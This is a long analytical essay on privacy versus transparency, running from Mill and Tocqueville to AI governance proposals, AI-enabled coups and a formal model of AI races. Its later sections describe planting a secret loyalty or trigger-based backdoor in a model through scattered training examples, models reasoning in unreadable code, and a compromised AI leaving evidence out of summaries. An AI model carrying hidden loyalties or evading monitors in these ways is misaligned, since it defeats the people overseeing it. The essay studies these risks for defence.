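Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, described the problem in *Democracy in America*. He asked a man in Pennsylvania why he had seen no free Black voters at the polls, though the law let them vote. The man said they feared ill-treatment, and that magistrates could not protect them because the majority was so prejudiced. Shadrach also observes that police cannot uphold a law most people think is wrong, but he presents this as a fact about how culture shapes law and does not discuss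 what it means for minorities.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill broadened Tocqueville's phrase "tyranny of the majority". A majority can oppress people through law, but also through disapproval, by refusing them work, business and company. Mill thought social disapproval could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because "it leaves fewer means of escape". He wanted society to use compulsion against people only to prevent harm to others. Under that rule, a majority could close a laboratory that was making a plague but not an unpopular church. The rule is harder to keep in a society without secrets, because people can find out about everything they might want to shun.

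*Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* argues that the oppression in Brin's historical examples depended at least partly on persuading a large and powerful part of society to target a weaker group openly. Exposure would not have stopped the oppression, because it was never secret. It concludes that helping minorities hide from hostile majorities, for example with encryption, matters more than being able to uncover secret plots. That ranking may not hold if technology makes secret plots far deadlier, but publicity is still a poor defence against abuses that most people approve of.

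Even a tolerant majority might make people worse off by seeing everything. In his essay "Concealment and Exposure" (1998), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines two writers meeting at a party soon after one has published a harsh review of the other's book. Both know about the review, but they talk, a little stiffly, about property and travel. If someone brought up the review, they would have to deal with it, and they might have nothing useful to say. Nagel thinks a society with many conflicting values needs this kind of reticence on a large scale. Once a fact about someone's beliefs or sex life is officially public, people feel obliged to take a position on it, which leads to many quarrels that could have been avoided.

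In partial reply, Shadrach suggests that exposing "social dark matter", his term for the important things that people have reasons to hide, would help people understand each other. He adds that a society gets stuck on problems it cannot discuss in public. This seems partly right, since attitudes to homosexuality softened in many countries as more gay people came out. But most of them chose when to do so and whom to tell. Surveillance would have exposed them decades earlier, when they could have gone to prison.

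The economist Timur Kuran gives a reason to doubt that surveillance would reveal what people think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. This can keep an unpopular government in place for years, since each opponent hears everyone else praising it and assumes that few people share their doubts. When some people speak up, others find it safer to join them, and the government may fall with almost no warning, as several did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

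Kuran's theory partly supports Shadrach, because revealing everyone's true views at once would end the pretence. But cameras and microphones record only what people say and do, and people who know that every conversation is public will keep up the pretence even at home. The dissidents of 1989 could at least talk to friends in private. Under full surveillance, an apparent majority might consist largely of people who feign agreement because they are afraid of one another.

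### The secret ballot

Elections are a good test of these arguments because democracies hide how each citizen votes but publish the total. The secrecy protects weak people from strong ones, which is why Bentham favoured it. A landlord who can't find out how a tenant voted can't punish the tenant for it, and a party that can't check how people voted has little reason to buy votes. Secrecy works only if it is compulsory, because if voters could prove how they had voted, the landlord would ask for the proof and draw conclusions from a refusal.

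A society without secrets would weaken the protection that Shadrach relies on to make it bearable, which is ordinary people's power to shut down organisations they object to. Those organisations could see who had voted against them. An employer, a police force or an AI company that people depended on could punish its opponents long before they became a majority.

Although Mill feared social pressure, he wanted voting to be open rather than secret in most cases. His *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) starts from the view that a vote is a form of power over other people. Voters are therefore obliged to consider the public interest rather than their own advantage, just as they would be if they alone decided the election. Mill argues that voting, like any public duty, should take place "under the eye and criticism of the public", because everyone has a right to complain if somebody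 does it dishonestly.

Mill accepted secret voting where intimidation was severe. He thought intimidation had been the main danger in Britain thirty years earlier, when landlords and employers could tell people how to vote, but that selfish voting had since become a greater danger. Parliament evidently disagreed, since it introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit made a more modern case for open voting in "Unveiling the Vote" (1990). One vote hardly ever changes the result of a large election, so a voter in a closed booth has little reason to think hard about the common good and can indulge a prejudice or a passing mood without consequence. But people care what others think of them. If they had to vote openly, they would want to be able to defend their choice, and it is easier to defend a choice to other people by appealing to shared interests. On this account,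 the desire for approval would give voters a reason to consider the common good even though their votes are unlikely to decide the election.

The effect of open voting depends largely on whose approval the voter wants. Somebody in a town with a large hostile majority can win approval by voting for whatever the majority wants, however badly it treats everybody else. The Black voters Tocqueville asked about faced plenty of public scrutiny. Open voting might improve the votes of secure people in a tolerant place, but they also had the least need for a secret ballot.

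*Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007) criticises Mill on different grounds, arguing that his view depends on a sharp line between public and private. That line fits badly with the different powers and responsibilities of voters and their representatives, and with legitimate differences of interest among voters. This seems right. Members of parliament make decisions for other people and have to answer to them, so those people need to know how their members voted. An ordinary voter has a tiny share of the power and answers to nobody in particular. If people owe disclosure in proportion to their power over others, it is consistent to publish parliament's votes and keep the electorate's secret.

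### Private people who can do great harm

Many writers on surveillance conclude that the powerful must be open and everyone else may keep their privacy. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "transparency"*, argues that people need private space to think and act in ways that would embarrass them in public. He says organisations are not people and should be open about everything except legitimate trade secrets, and that most of their secrets are valuable only for a short time. In his reply to Brin, he supports cameras trained on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but opposes surveillance of everyone without a warrant or probable cause.

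Brin's question about who counts as powerful makes this rule harder to apply, but usually not unworkable, because courts and legislatures can list the offices and companies that must disclose. The rule is harder still to apply to a private person who has no office, money or followers but could kill a million people.

Bostrom's paper explores that possibility by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this history, the physicist Leo Szilard realises this in 1933 and wants to keep it secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would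 spread the knowledge. Even if the government banned nuclear physics, somebody would work out the method, boast about it or leak it.

So Bostrom agrees with Shadrach that such a secret would get out, but expects terrible consequences. The "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

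- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, including things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require countries to cooperate.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The 99% figure bears on Shadrach's assumption because almost everyone in Bostrom's scenario opposes the attacker, but their opposition makes no difference, since they do not know who the attacker is until a city has been destroyed. Bostrom argues that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions of this type. In some cases the system would have to be running before anyone made the discovery. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable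 to be confident that it is false.

The disagreement among these writers comes down to three claims that are hard to hold together:

- Private people are entitled to keep most of what they do to themselves.
- Society must be able to stop anyone who tries to kill millions.
- Technology will let a private person kill millions after preparing in secret.

Bostrom would give up privacy if the claim about technology turns out to be true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too much on governance has drawbacks of its own. Schneier would keep privacy, so he has to either share Hanson's doubts or accept that some attacks will succeed. Brin would give up privacy in the street but keep it at home, so his proposal would not help against a weapon that, in Bostrom's phrase, "any halfwit" could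 make at the kitchen sink. Shadrach expects privacy to disappear almost everywhere but still leaves the most determined people unwatched, so in effect he gives up the demand that society must always be able to stop them.

A worldwide surveillance system would also concentrate power in its operators. Brin's answer would be to let everyone watch them, but that is difficult when they are looking for dangerous knowledge. A public feed from a laboratory where somebody was making an easily built weapon would teach viewers how to build it. The operators would therefore have to hide what they were looking for, and outsiders could not tell whether they were searching for plague-makers or dissidents. A public rule about what they may search for would help, but somebody would have to check confidentially that they followed it.

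Bostrom suggests narrower measures that would give partial protection. Laboratories that work with dangerous organisms could run background checks on their staff. A few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. These measures apply only to particular activities, which keeps much of the usual rule intact. They would not work if people could do the same dangerous things with ordinary equipment.

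### Private conversations with AI

AI companies already face a version of this choice. Conversations with a chatbot can be intimate, but some are preparation for an attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was requiring business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but thought it essential for catching sophisticated attacks spread over several requests. An OpenAI manager gave an example in which neither of two conversations need look alarming on its own: someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in the first, and about remote access and what security tools can detect in the second.

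OpenAI has promised some business customers "zero data retention", meaning it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems compatible with this promise judged each interaction separately. The company was testing a new system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, without the text. Customers can hold the data themselves or hold the keys to it. If this works, it will reduce the conflict between privacy and safety. But someone still has to decide what triggers the signal, and the system is not available to people using ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

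*AI 2040*, a 2026 plan, would apply total research transparency only to the data centres that train AI. Those that serve customers "would remain private", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This looks like the usual rule of openness for the powerful and privacy for everyone else.

The detailed terms are less private than that summary suggests. Operators would have to keep logs whenever an AI worked in a dangerous field, such as robot building or research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs, and some of the ordinary conversations that operators had kept, to the research centres for safety researchers to study. Most everyday use could go unrecorded, but only on models behind the most advanced ones, and refusals and automatic filters for misuse would still apply. Users of the most advanced models would have to accept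 that the operator might keep a record.

A critic of the plan has worked through its limits on computing power, which the authors measure in H100s, AI chips that cost about $40,000 each. Worldwide, the plan would allow the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for consumer use with a promise of no retention, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion with no such promise. If the world used its full allowance, about one millionth of that computing power would be fully private. These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts, and a private chat needs far less computing power than a robot factory. But the authors expect AI to do most of the world's work, so the logs would cover much of life.

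*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that defends the plan, replies that people already live with this kind of monitoring. Before a mass shooting in Canada that killed eight people in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided not to. The post also claims that only this plan, with its zero retention for consumers, would end such monitoring. That claim is too strong, because a company or a legislature could adopt zero retention without the rest of the plan. The Canadian case also shows that monitoring can achieve little when nobody acts on what it finds.

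The critic is more worried about governments. The plan would give them physical access to the equipment that handles people's conversations, and it would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which people can use unobserved. If the US or China cheated on the limits to AI development, the other could shut down its chips, but the plan has no comparable penalty for a government that secretly starts reading its citizens' conversations. Supporters answer that several countries would have strong AI companies, which could compete for customers by proving that they did not spy. That might help a business in Europe more than a dissident in a country that blocks foreign services.

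One of the plan's authors has since said that it would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. One objection in the same discussion was that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics. An author agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought that by then the world might have built good enough defences to prevent the worst.

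## Whether open AI research would stop a small group taking power

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the AI 2040 plan, once thought secrecy would make advanced AI safer. He reasoned that if companies announced each advance, their rivals would race harder, and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used the technology to seize power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He had come to worry about how few people would know that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work.

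### A few dozen people and a president

In April 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected company leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, even while using it to build more powerful systems, because publicity might cause a backlash, spur on competitors or get the project shut down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. Secrecy about AGI would leave a few dozen people to check whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

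Kokotajlo thinks the group would include the US president even if the company's leaders wanted power for themselves:

1. If the president knows nothing and an employee exposes the project, the White House may shut it down.
2. If the company has already told the president that the technology is dangerous and that China must not get it, the president will see the employee as a traitor.
3. The White House can then help the company tighten its security and discredit anyone who talks.
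4. Probably no other part of the government can stop the project without the president's approval.

The last step is more convincing for a private company than it would have been for the Manhattan Project. Congress could have cut off the money for the bomb, but a company funded by customers and investors does not need a budget from Congress. Legislators would have to pass a law to stop it, and the president could veto that law. The first step is less certain, since a president who found out late might prefer to take over the project.

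Kokotajlo thought the group would most likely lose control of its AI after wrongly concluding that the AI shared its aims. If the AI did obey the group, its members would have more power than anyone has ever had. They might abuse that power without having planned to, for example by asking the AI how to avoid a trial if they feared prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo gave up on secrecy partly because he decided rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. Secrecy also tends to fail against the people it is meant to keep out. Stalin, for example, knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said security experts at the big AI companies assume China has already broken in. He had also believed that the way to keep AGI from bad people was for good people to build it first, but he came to think that good people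 would be tempted too.

Kokotajlo's compromise is to publish what the newest models can do while keeping the weights from terrorists. Once a model reached an agreed score, its developer would have to publish the results of its best internal models. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally. It would publish a safety case, a written argument that its models are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. He guesses that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case. He admits that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions.

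One reader of the essay objected that such openness would show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money. Another replied that this is bad for safety only if companies with a comfortable lead use it to be careful. Kokotajlo used to assume they would. If they use the lead to go faster instead, helping rivals catch up does much less harm to safety.

### Three ways to do without supporters

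Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes three ways in which AI could remove this check:

- An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader.
- Somebody plants a secret loyalty in AI systems that governments and armies later adopt.
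- A few people get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

These can combine. A chief executive whose researchers are all obedient AI systems could tell them to plant a loyalty in the next generation of AI. Each generation would pass it on until one controlled military robots. That system might not need many robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Forethought was writing about AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the routes through the army also require armies to let AI act without human soldiers.

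Publishing information would help most when a small group has sole access to an AI capability, because rivals and legislators who know about it can demand access or restrict its use. It would help least when AI systems are openly made to obey one leader, because the public already knows. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems across the government will put presidential orders first. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the courts let it go ahead.

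Forethought wants companies to disclose more about their models and to have much tighter security, mainly for the models themselves. Companies would report what their models can do, who uses them and for what, how much computing power each use gets, what the models are trained to do, and how well the safeguards work. Where publishing the full report would help criminals or threaten national security, the public would get a shortened version. The full report would go to officials, legislators from every major party, expert bodies and many employees, and auditors would check that the cuts were justified.

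The security would stop people from stealing the weights, running a model without its restrictions or tampering with its training. Forethought considers senior executives the main threat, so it wants rules that bind them too, whereas most companies design their security on the assumption that executives can be trusted. Separate teams would handle different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. The company would store a hash of the finished weights in several safe places, so that any later change to the model would be detectable.

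Some conflict between oversight and security remains, because auditors who look for a secret loyalty need the training code, the data and the history of changes, which together contain most of the company's algorithmic secrets. Forethought also expects some executives to demand sole access to the best models on security grounds, which would create the danger that the security was meant to prevent. A security rule that keeps out spies and junior staff but exempts the chief executive makes a takeover easier.

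Forethought would also limit who has access to some capabilities. It would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to those defending critical systems, and let several government bodies oversee military research without publishing it. It strongly opposes letting only one person or group hold any of these capabilities.

### Four regimes for AI research

The AI 2040 plan goes much further on research. It describes a deal in which the United States and China slow AI down together, and each can check that the other is complying without having to trust it. The weights must be safe from foreign governments, but the public must still be able to use advanced models, which the plan calls perhaps the most important kind of transparency. The plan compares four regimes and gives a very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each.

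| Regime | What leaves the research centres | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, documents and experimental results; weights go only to secure centres that serve customers | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Censored reports, weights for the secure centres, and researchers on their way home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for the secure centres; researchers and auditors must stay on site | About 14% |
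| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | None, as there is nothing new to leak |

The authors favour total transparency over filtering. They guess that total transparency would leak 67% of progress, not all of it, because some progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay hidden. They guess that filtering would still leak 47%, because researchers can remember a good idea and take it home. On these numbers, filtering prevents less than a third of the leakage that total transparency would cause, and it removes most of the public's ability to check what companies are doing. The authors say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts. Their preference depends quite heavily on the gap between the two guesses, so a finding that filtering leaked only 20%, say, would weaken it.

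The leaks would help secret projects that break the deal, but the paper argues that bad regulation is the greater danger, because officials who cannot consult independent experts have to rely on the companies they regulate. It proposes limiting the harm from leaks by slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

Total research transparency applies to research centres but not to centres that serve customers. The plan would sort the research centres' information into three stores. The first holds weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items, and nobody, including the company's own researchers, can look at it directly. The second holds everything else, such as code, the instructions people give to AI systems and the reasoning those systems write down. People can read it directly only on site. The third is public and records everything that goes in or out.

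Anyone can ask for material from the second store, or have an AI search and summarise it. Anyone can also buy computing time at a research centre and experiment on a half-trained model, just as the company's staff can. To make it hard to smuggle the weights out, the centre sends out only about one megabyte of data per second. People bid for this capacity, and whatever a bidder receives also goes into the free public store.

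At that speed, a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or about a terabyte, would take about 12 days to send out. Theft would still be possible under this limit, but a thief would have to buy the whole channel for those 12 days and disguise the weights as something else while everybody could inspect the traffic.

### Following one secret loyalty

Suppose the head of an AI company wants the next model to take her side in any political crisis. She tells the company's research AI to write a few thousand training examples that teach this and scatter them among millions of harmless ones.

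Under total research transparency, her instruction, the AI's reasoning and the code that mixed in the examples would go into the readable store, and American and Chinese monitors would record each step. A student in Brazil could ask for them, or buy computing time and compare the model before and after that stage of training. The company's competitors could do the same, and they have the expertise and a good reason to look. The plan's proponents think this would nearly end the threat, unless the two governments colluded to keep secrets from the world.

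That seems too confident. The plan hides a significant part of the training data, and the examples could be in that part. Investigators would then have to notice the instruction or the code, and a careful executive would make both look innocent. Most people would also need an AI to search so many records, and if that AI were already loyal to the executive, it might leave the evidence out of its summary. Even so, she could not erase the record, and someone could still expose her by asking the right question about it.

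Under filtered transparency, the same record would exist, but only staff and auditors inside the boundary could read it. The plan describes a scenario in which several American companies train a political bias they share into their models. The American auditors might be too busy to notice or might share the bias, and the Chinese auditors might also be too busy or might not care. The public report would then not mention it. A researcher who noticed could still talk after going home, so the executive would need everyone who had seen the examples to keep quiet.

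Auditors also have to know what to ask. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes preparing a 2026 report on several AI companies for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Her team had to justify every question in advance by linking it to the risk of losing control of AI, and the companies could remove anything they liked from the answers. The team could not ask open questions such as how a company trains its models. Under such rules, auditors will find a secret loyalty only if they already suspect one.

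Under algorithmic security, a researcher who found the examples could tell the on-site auditors, but could not leave or send a message out. If the auditors did nothing, the researcher would have nobody else to tell. By the paper's own account, outsiders could not exercise meaningful oversight in this regime. Customers could still test the finished model, as they could under filtering, but a model trained to change its behavior on a particular signal would behave normally until it received that signal.

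A shutdown would stop her from training the new model, but it would not remove a loyalty she had planted in an earlier one, which people might go on using for years. Researchers would at least have longer to look for that loyalty, if the company let them examine the earlier model.

### Costs and side effects of openness

On one view, total research transparency would change companies' incentives as well as what they can hide. Many models now reason in ordinary words, so people can check their reasoning for bad intentions. A model might perform better if it reasoned in a code people can't read, and each company has a reason to work on this in case its rivals do. If everyone could see and copy the result, no company would gain much from it. Companies that were behind could also catch up, so several countries would have comparable AI, and people whose own government fed them propaganda might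 get a more honest answer from a foreign model.

The paper acknowledges that openness could discourage some safety research, the same problem that Charnock and colleagues see in disclosure rules. The problem looks modest under openness, because an outsider could buy computing time and run any potentially embarrassing test that a company had avoided.

The plan also predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would oppose the idea. This is a more serious problem, because the idea needs the consent of the people whose power it is supposed to limit. Cotra supports total research transparency, but says it would require the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects the world to end up with something weaker that relies on outside auditors.

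### A waiting period, and a public one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that would restrict companies much less. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to make it safe. His greatest concern is a loop in which each model builds its successor without any human understanding the process. To prevent this, he wants a law barring companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could later lengthen the wait.

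Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the shorter period shows how hard it is for AI companies to balance safety against investors who want new models quickly. If the point of no return is six more generations of models away, as Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, six 14-day waits would gain the world 84 days.

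More detailed forecasts produce similar results. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

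A waiting period also does little about concentrated power. Anthropic's promise covers only research to make future models more capable, so the company can still use the new model for other purposes during the 14 days. And a wait doesn't give anyone outside the company access to the model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no model should help to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies could take time to add safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. For example, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for such research only if Fable, its public counterpart, had already been released.

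Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model should certainly not let that model design the next one. If the company's monitors cannot catch a customer making a biological weapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data. He expects the gap between internal and public models to widen unless a rule prevents it, because preparing a model for the public slows research, and income from customers matters less over time to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing an estimate in a leaked investor letter that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

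The comparison between customers and research is not quite fair, because a company can choose its researchers but not its customers, some of whom will want to kill people. A model could be safe with vetted staff and still too dangerous to sell. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Patel's rule would have kept those models out of Anthropic's research as well. The rule would therefore give the company a strong reason both to improve the filters and to call them good enough too early.

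AdamYedidia likes the amendment but doubts that 90 days without incident would be much evidence that a model was safe to use for research. A model with hidden aims might well behave for that long. Under the rule, the public would at least know roughly what companies have, and independent researchers could test it. But if the public version refuses some tasks and the internal version does not, only insiders can use the model for those tasks. Depending on what the company filters out, these might include the hacking and weapons research that Forethought fears most.

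### Giving the weights away

Under every proposal so far, somebody still controls the machines that run the most advanced models. Open-weight models offer a different remedy because users can run them on their own computers. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June, but it could not have switched off copies on its customers' computers.

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents living under authoritarian governments, values open models because activists can run them without a company or the police reading their questions. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned about research. He argued in 2025 that American companies had stopped sharing the ideas everyone's progress depended on, while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, and that this threatened democracy as well as American business. In *Open-Sourcing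 Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues counted wider control over AI among the benefits of releasing model weights. They thought the risks might outweigh the benefits for some very capable models, and looked for other ways to share control.

In work on democratising AI, Seger has also pointed out that people use the phrase for several different things. They may want more people to use AI, help develop it, share its profits or have a say in how it is governed. Releasing weights helps a good deal with use and development but much less with sharing profits, and it gives nobody a say in what a company trains next.

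Openness can also make AI systems less uniform. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran millions of copies of their best few models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. People who have the weights can retrain a model as they like, so the copies need not all share one company's values or one hidden loyalty. But a hidden loyalty could survive retraining, and the person doing the retraining might not know about it.

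The main reply is that weights are of limited use without computers. If a dissident group and a government have the same model, but the group can run ten copies and the government ten million, the government can still watch, plan and persuade on a much larger scale. Forethought makes the related point that sole access can persist when everyone has the model but only a few can afford to run it at full strength. The first heading in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, is "Two labs will soon control most of the world's compute". Publishing weights or algorithms would not change that concentration, and if every company had the same methods, the one with the most computers would win.

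The dissident's ten copies may still be plenty for encrypting messages, translating documents or checking official claims, the kinds of uses Gladstein has in mind, but they would not help much against a coup.

Somebody also has to pay to train open models. In its 2025 report, Forethought cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company that gives its model away may struggle to earn that back, so future free models could come mostly from governments or companies they support. A state might release a free model to win influence abroad, and it could train in its own view of history or something worse. Anyone who downloaded the model could test it and keep it forever, but would depend on that state for the next one. This may still be worth accepting for someone living under a different government, because a foreign state has less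 power to arrest them than their own does.

Any model weights that reach dissidents also reach criminals, so Kokotajlo's compromise and the AI 2040 plan both keep the most advanced weights secure.

### Knowing without being able to act

Most of these proposals assume that people who learn about a plot can do something about it. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay doubted this, arguing that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI will hold all the power. The reader expected that power would pass to the president if the developers told the president, and that the government would take control of the process if they told the public and tried to organise a democratic decision. If the reader is right, openness would affect which small group took power but would not stop one from taking it.

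This is probably right if a single system is about to outclass everything else, but it is less convincing while several companies have similar models and still need people. Employees can resign, customers can leave, courts can order a company to stop, and suppliers can refuse to sell it chips, but they can only act in time if they know there is a reason to. Forethought also notes that soldiers in established democracies stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to do the same. Exposing a plot makes it more likely to fail because each soldier knows that the others have heard about it too.

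Besides public information, Forethought wants contracts that let both the government and the AI company veto dangerous projects, independent boards that can overrule a chief executive, and armies that buy AI from several suppliers. It also wants employees to keep their influence over development even after AI can do their jobs. Legislators, auditors and rival parties should have access to advanced models, because otherwise they will be arguing against people with far better advice. A determined leader could abolish some of these safeguards, but could not rewrite a contract with another institution without that institution's agreement. Many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power might also be unwilling to spend years dismantling safeguards to create one.

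These powers have to exist before anyone needs them. While an AI company depends on a thousand researchers, they can stop a plan by refusing to work on it. Once AI has replaced them, they have no work to withhold, even if the company publishes the plan. Soldiers lose the same leverage once robots can do their jobs, and taxpayers lose it once a government can fund itself from what its machines produce.

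The AI 2040 plan would give the American and Chinese governments a way to act against each other that would still work once human labour was no longer needed. Inspectors from both countries would be inside the research centres, and each country could disable the other's chips, so neither government could easily ignore what the public found out about it. But this works only if the other government objects. If an American president were using AI to take over the United States, people there would have to hope that China minded enough to intervene.

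## Formal models of when disclosure helps or harms

Inspectors who checked that the United States and China were keeping a deal on AI would also learn which country was ahead and by how much. That knowledge might calm the two governments, or it might frighten the one behind into taking risks. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out which is more likely using models that specify what each party knows, wants and can do. The results depend on these assumptions, so it matters how well they fit AI companies.

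### Control and monopoly

Bostrom asked, without using equations, how each of his six kinds of openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever has such an AI to use it for the common good.

Bostrom favored openness about safety methods most, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. He thought openness about goals was generally good too, since rivals who expect to share in a winner's success have less reason to cut corners. He was less sure about openness about capabilities. It helps society prepare, but it also helps a government tell when to take over the leading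 project, and it could make a race worse.

Openness about science and source code worried him most. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to add once the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can add it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival. But the same closeness also reduces the risk that one developer will monopolise the benefits.

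Openness doesn't always prevent a monopoly. Sharing algorithms doesn't spread computing power, which may be the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is instead one last insight, openness could help a small group take control of the future, because the group would only have to add that insight to what everyone already knew. The cost of training the largest models suggests that computing power is the more important bottleneck at present.

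Bostrom also considered being open early in development and closed later, as OpenAI's founders privately planned. Anything published early would probably have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. But a company that can reverse its openness has not committed to sharing the final result, which was the main reason to want openness.

### Two teams and a precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close races into a game with these rules:

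- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

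The variable e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others are doing, and that level depends on what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same s. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now runs a slightly higher risk when it does. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

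s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the result is

s = c/(en − e + 1), with a maximum of 1.

Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak teams gamble.

If every capability is public, what counts is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's, and winning that way would be worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays put only if overtaking is no better, so the leader can be no more careful than

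s = Δ/e, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.7. The first team wins by a score of 0.8 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both capabilities are public, the gap of 0.2 between them lowers the winner's safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

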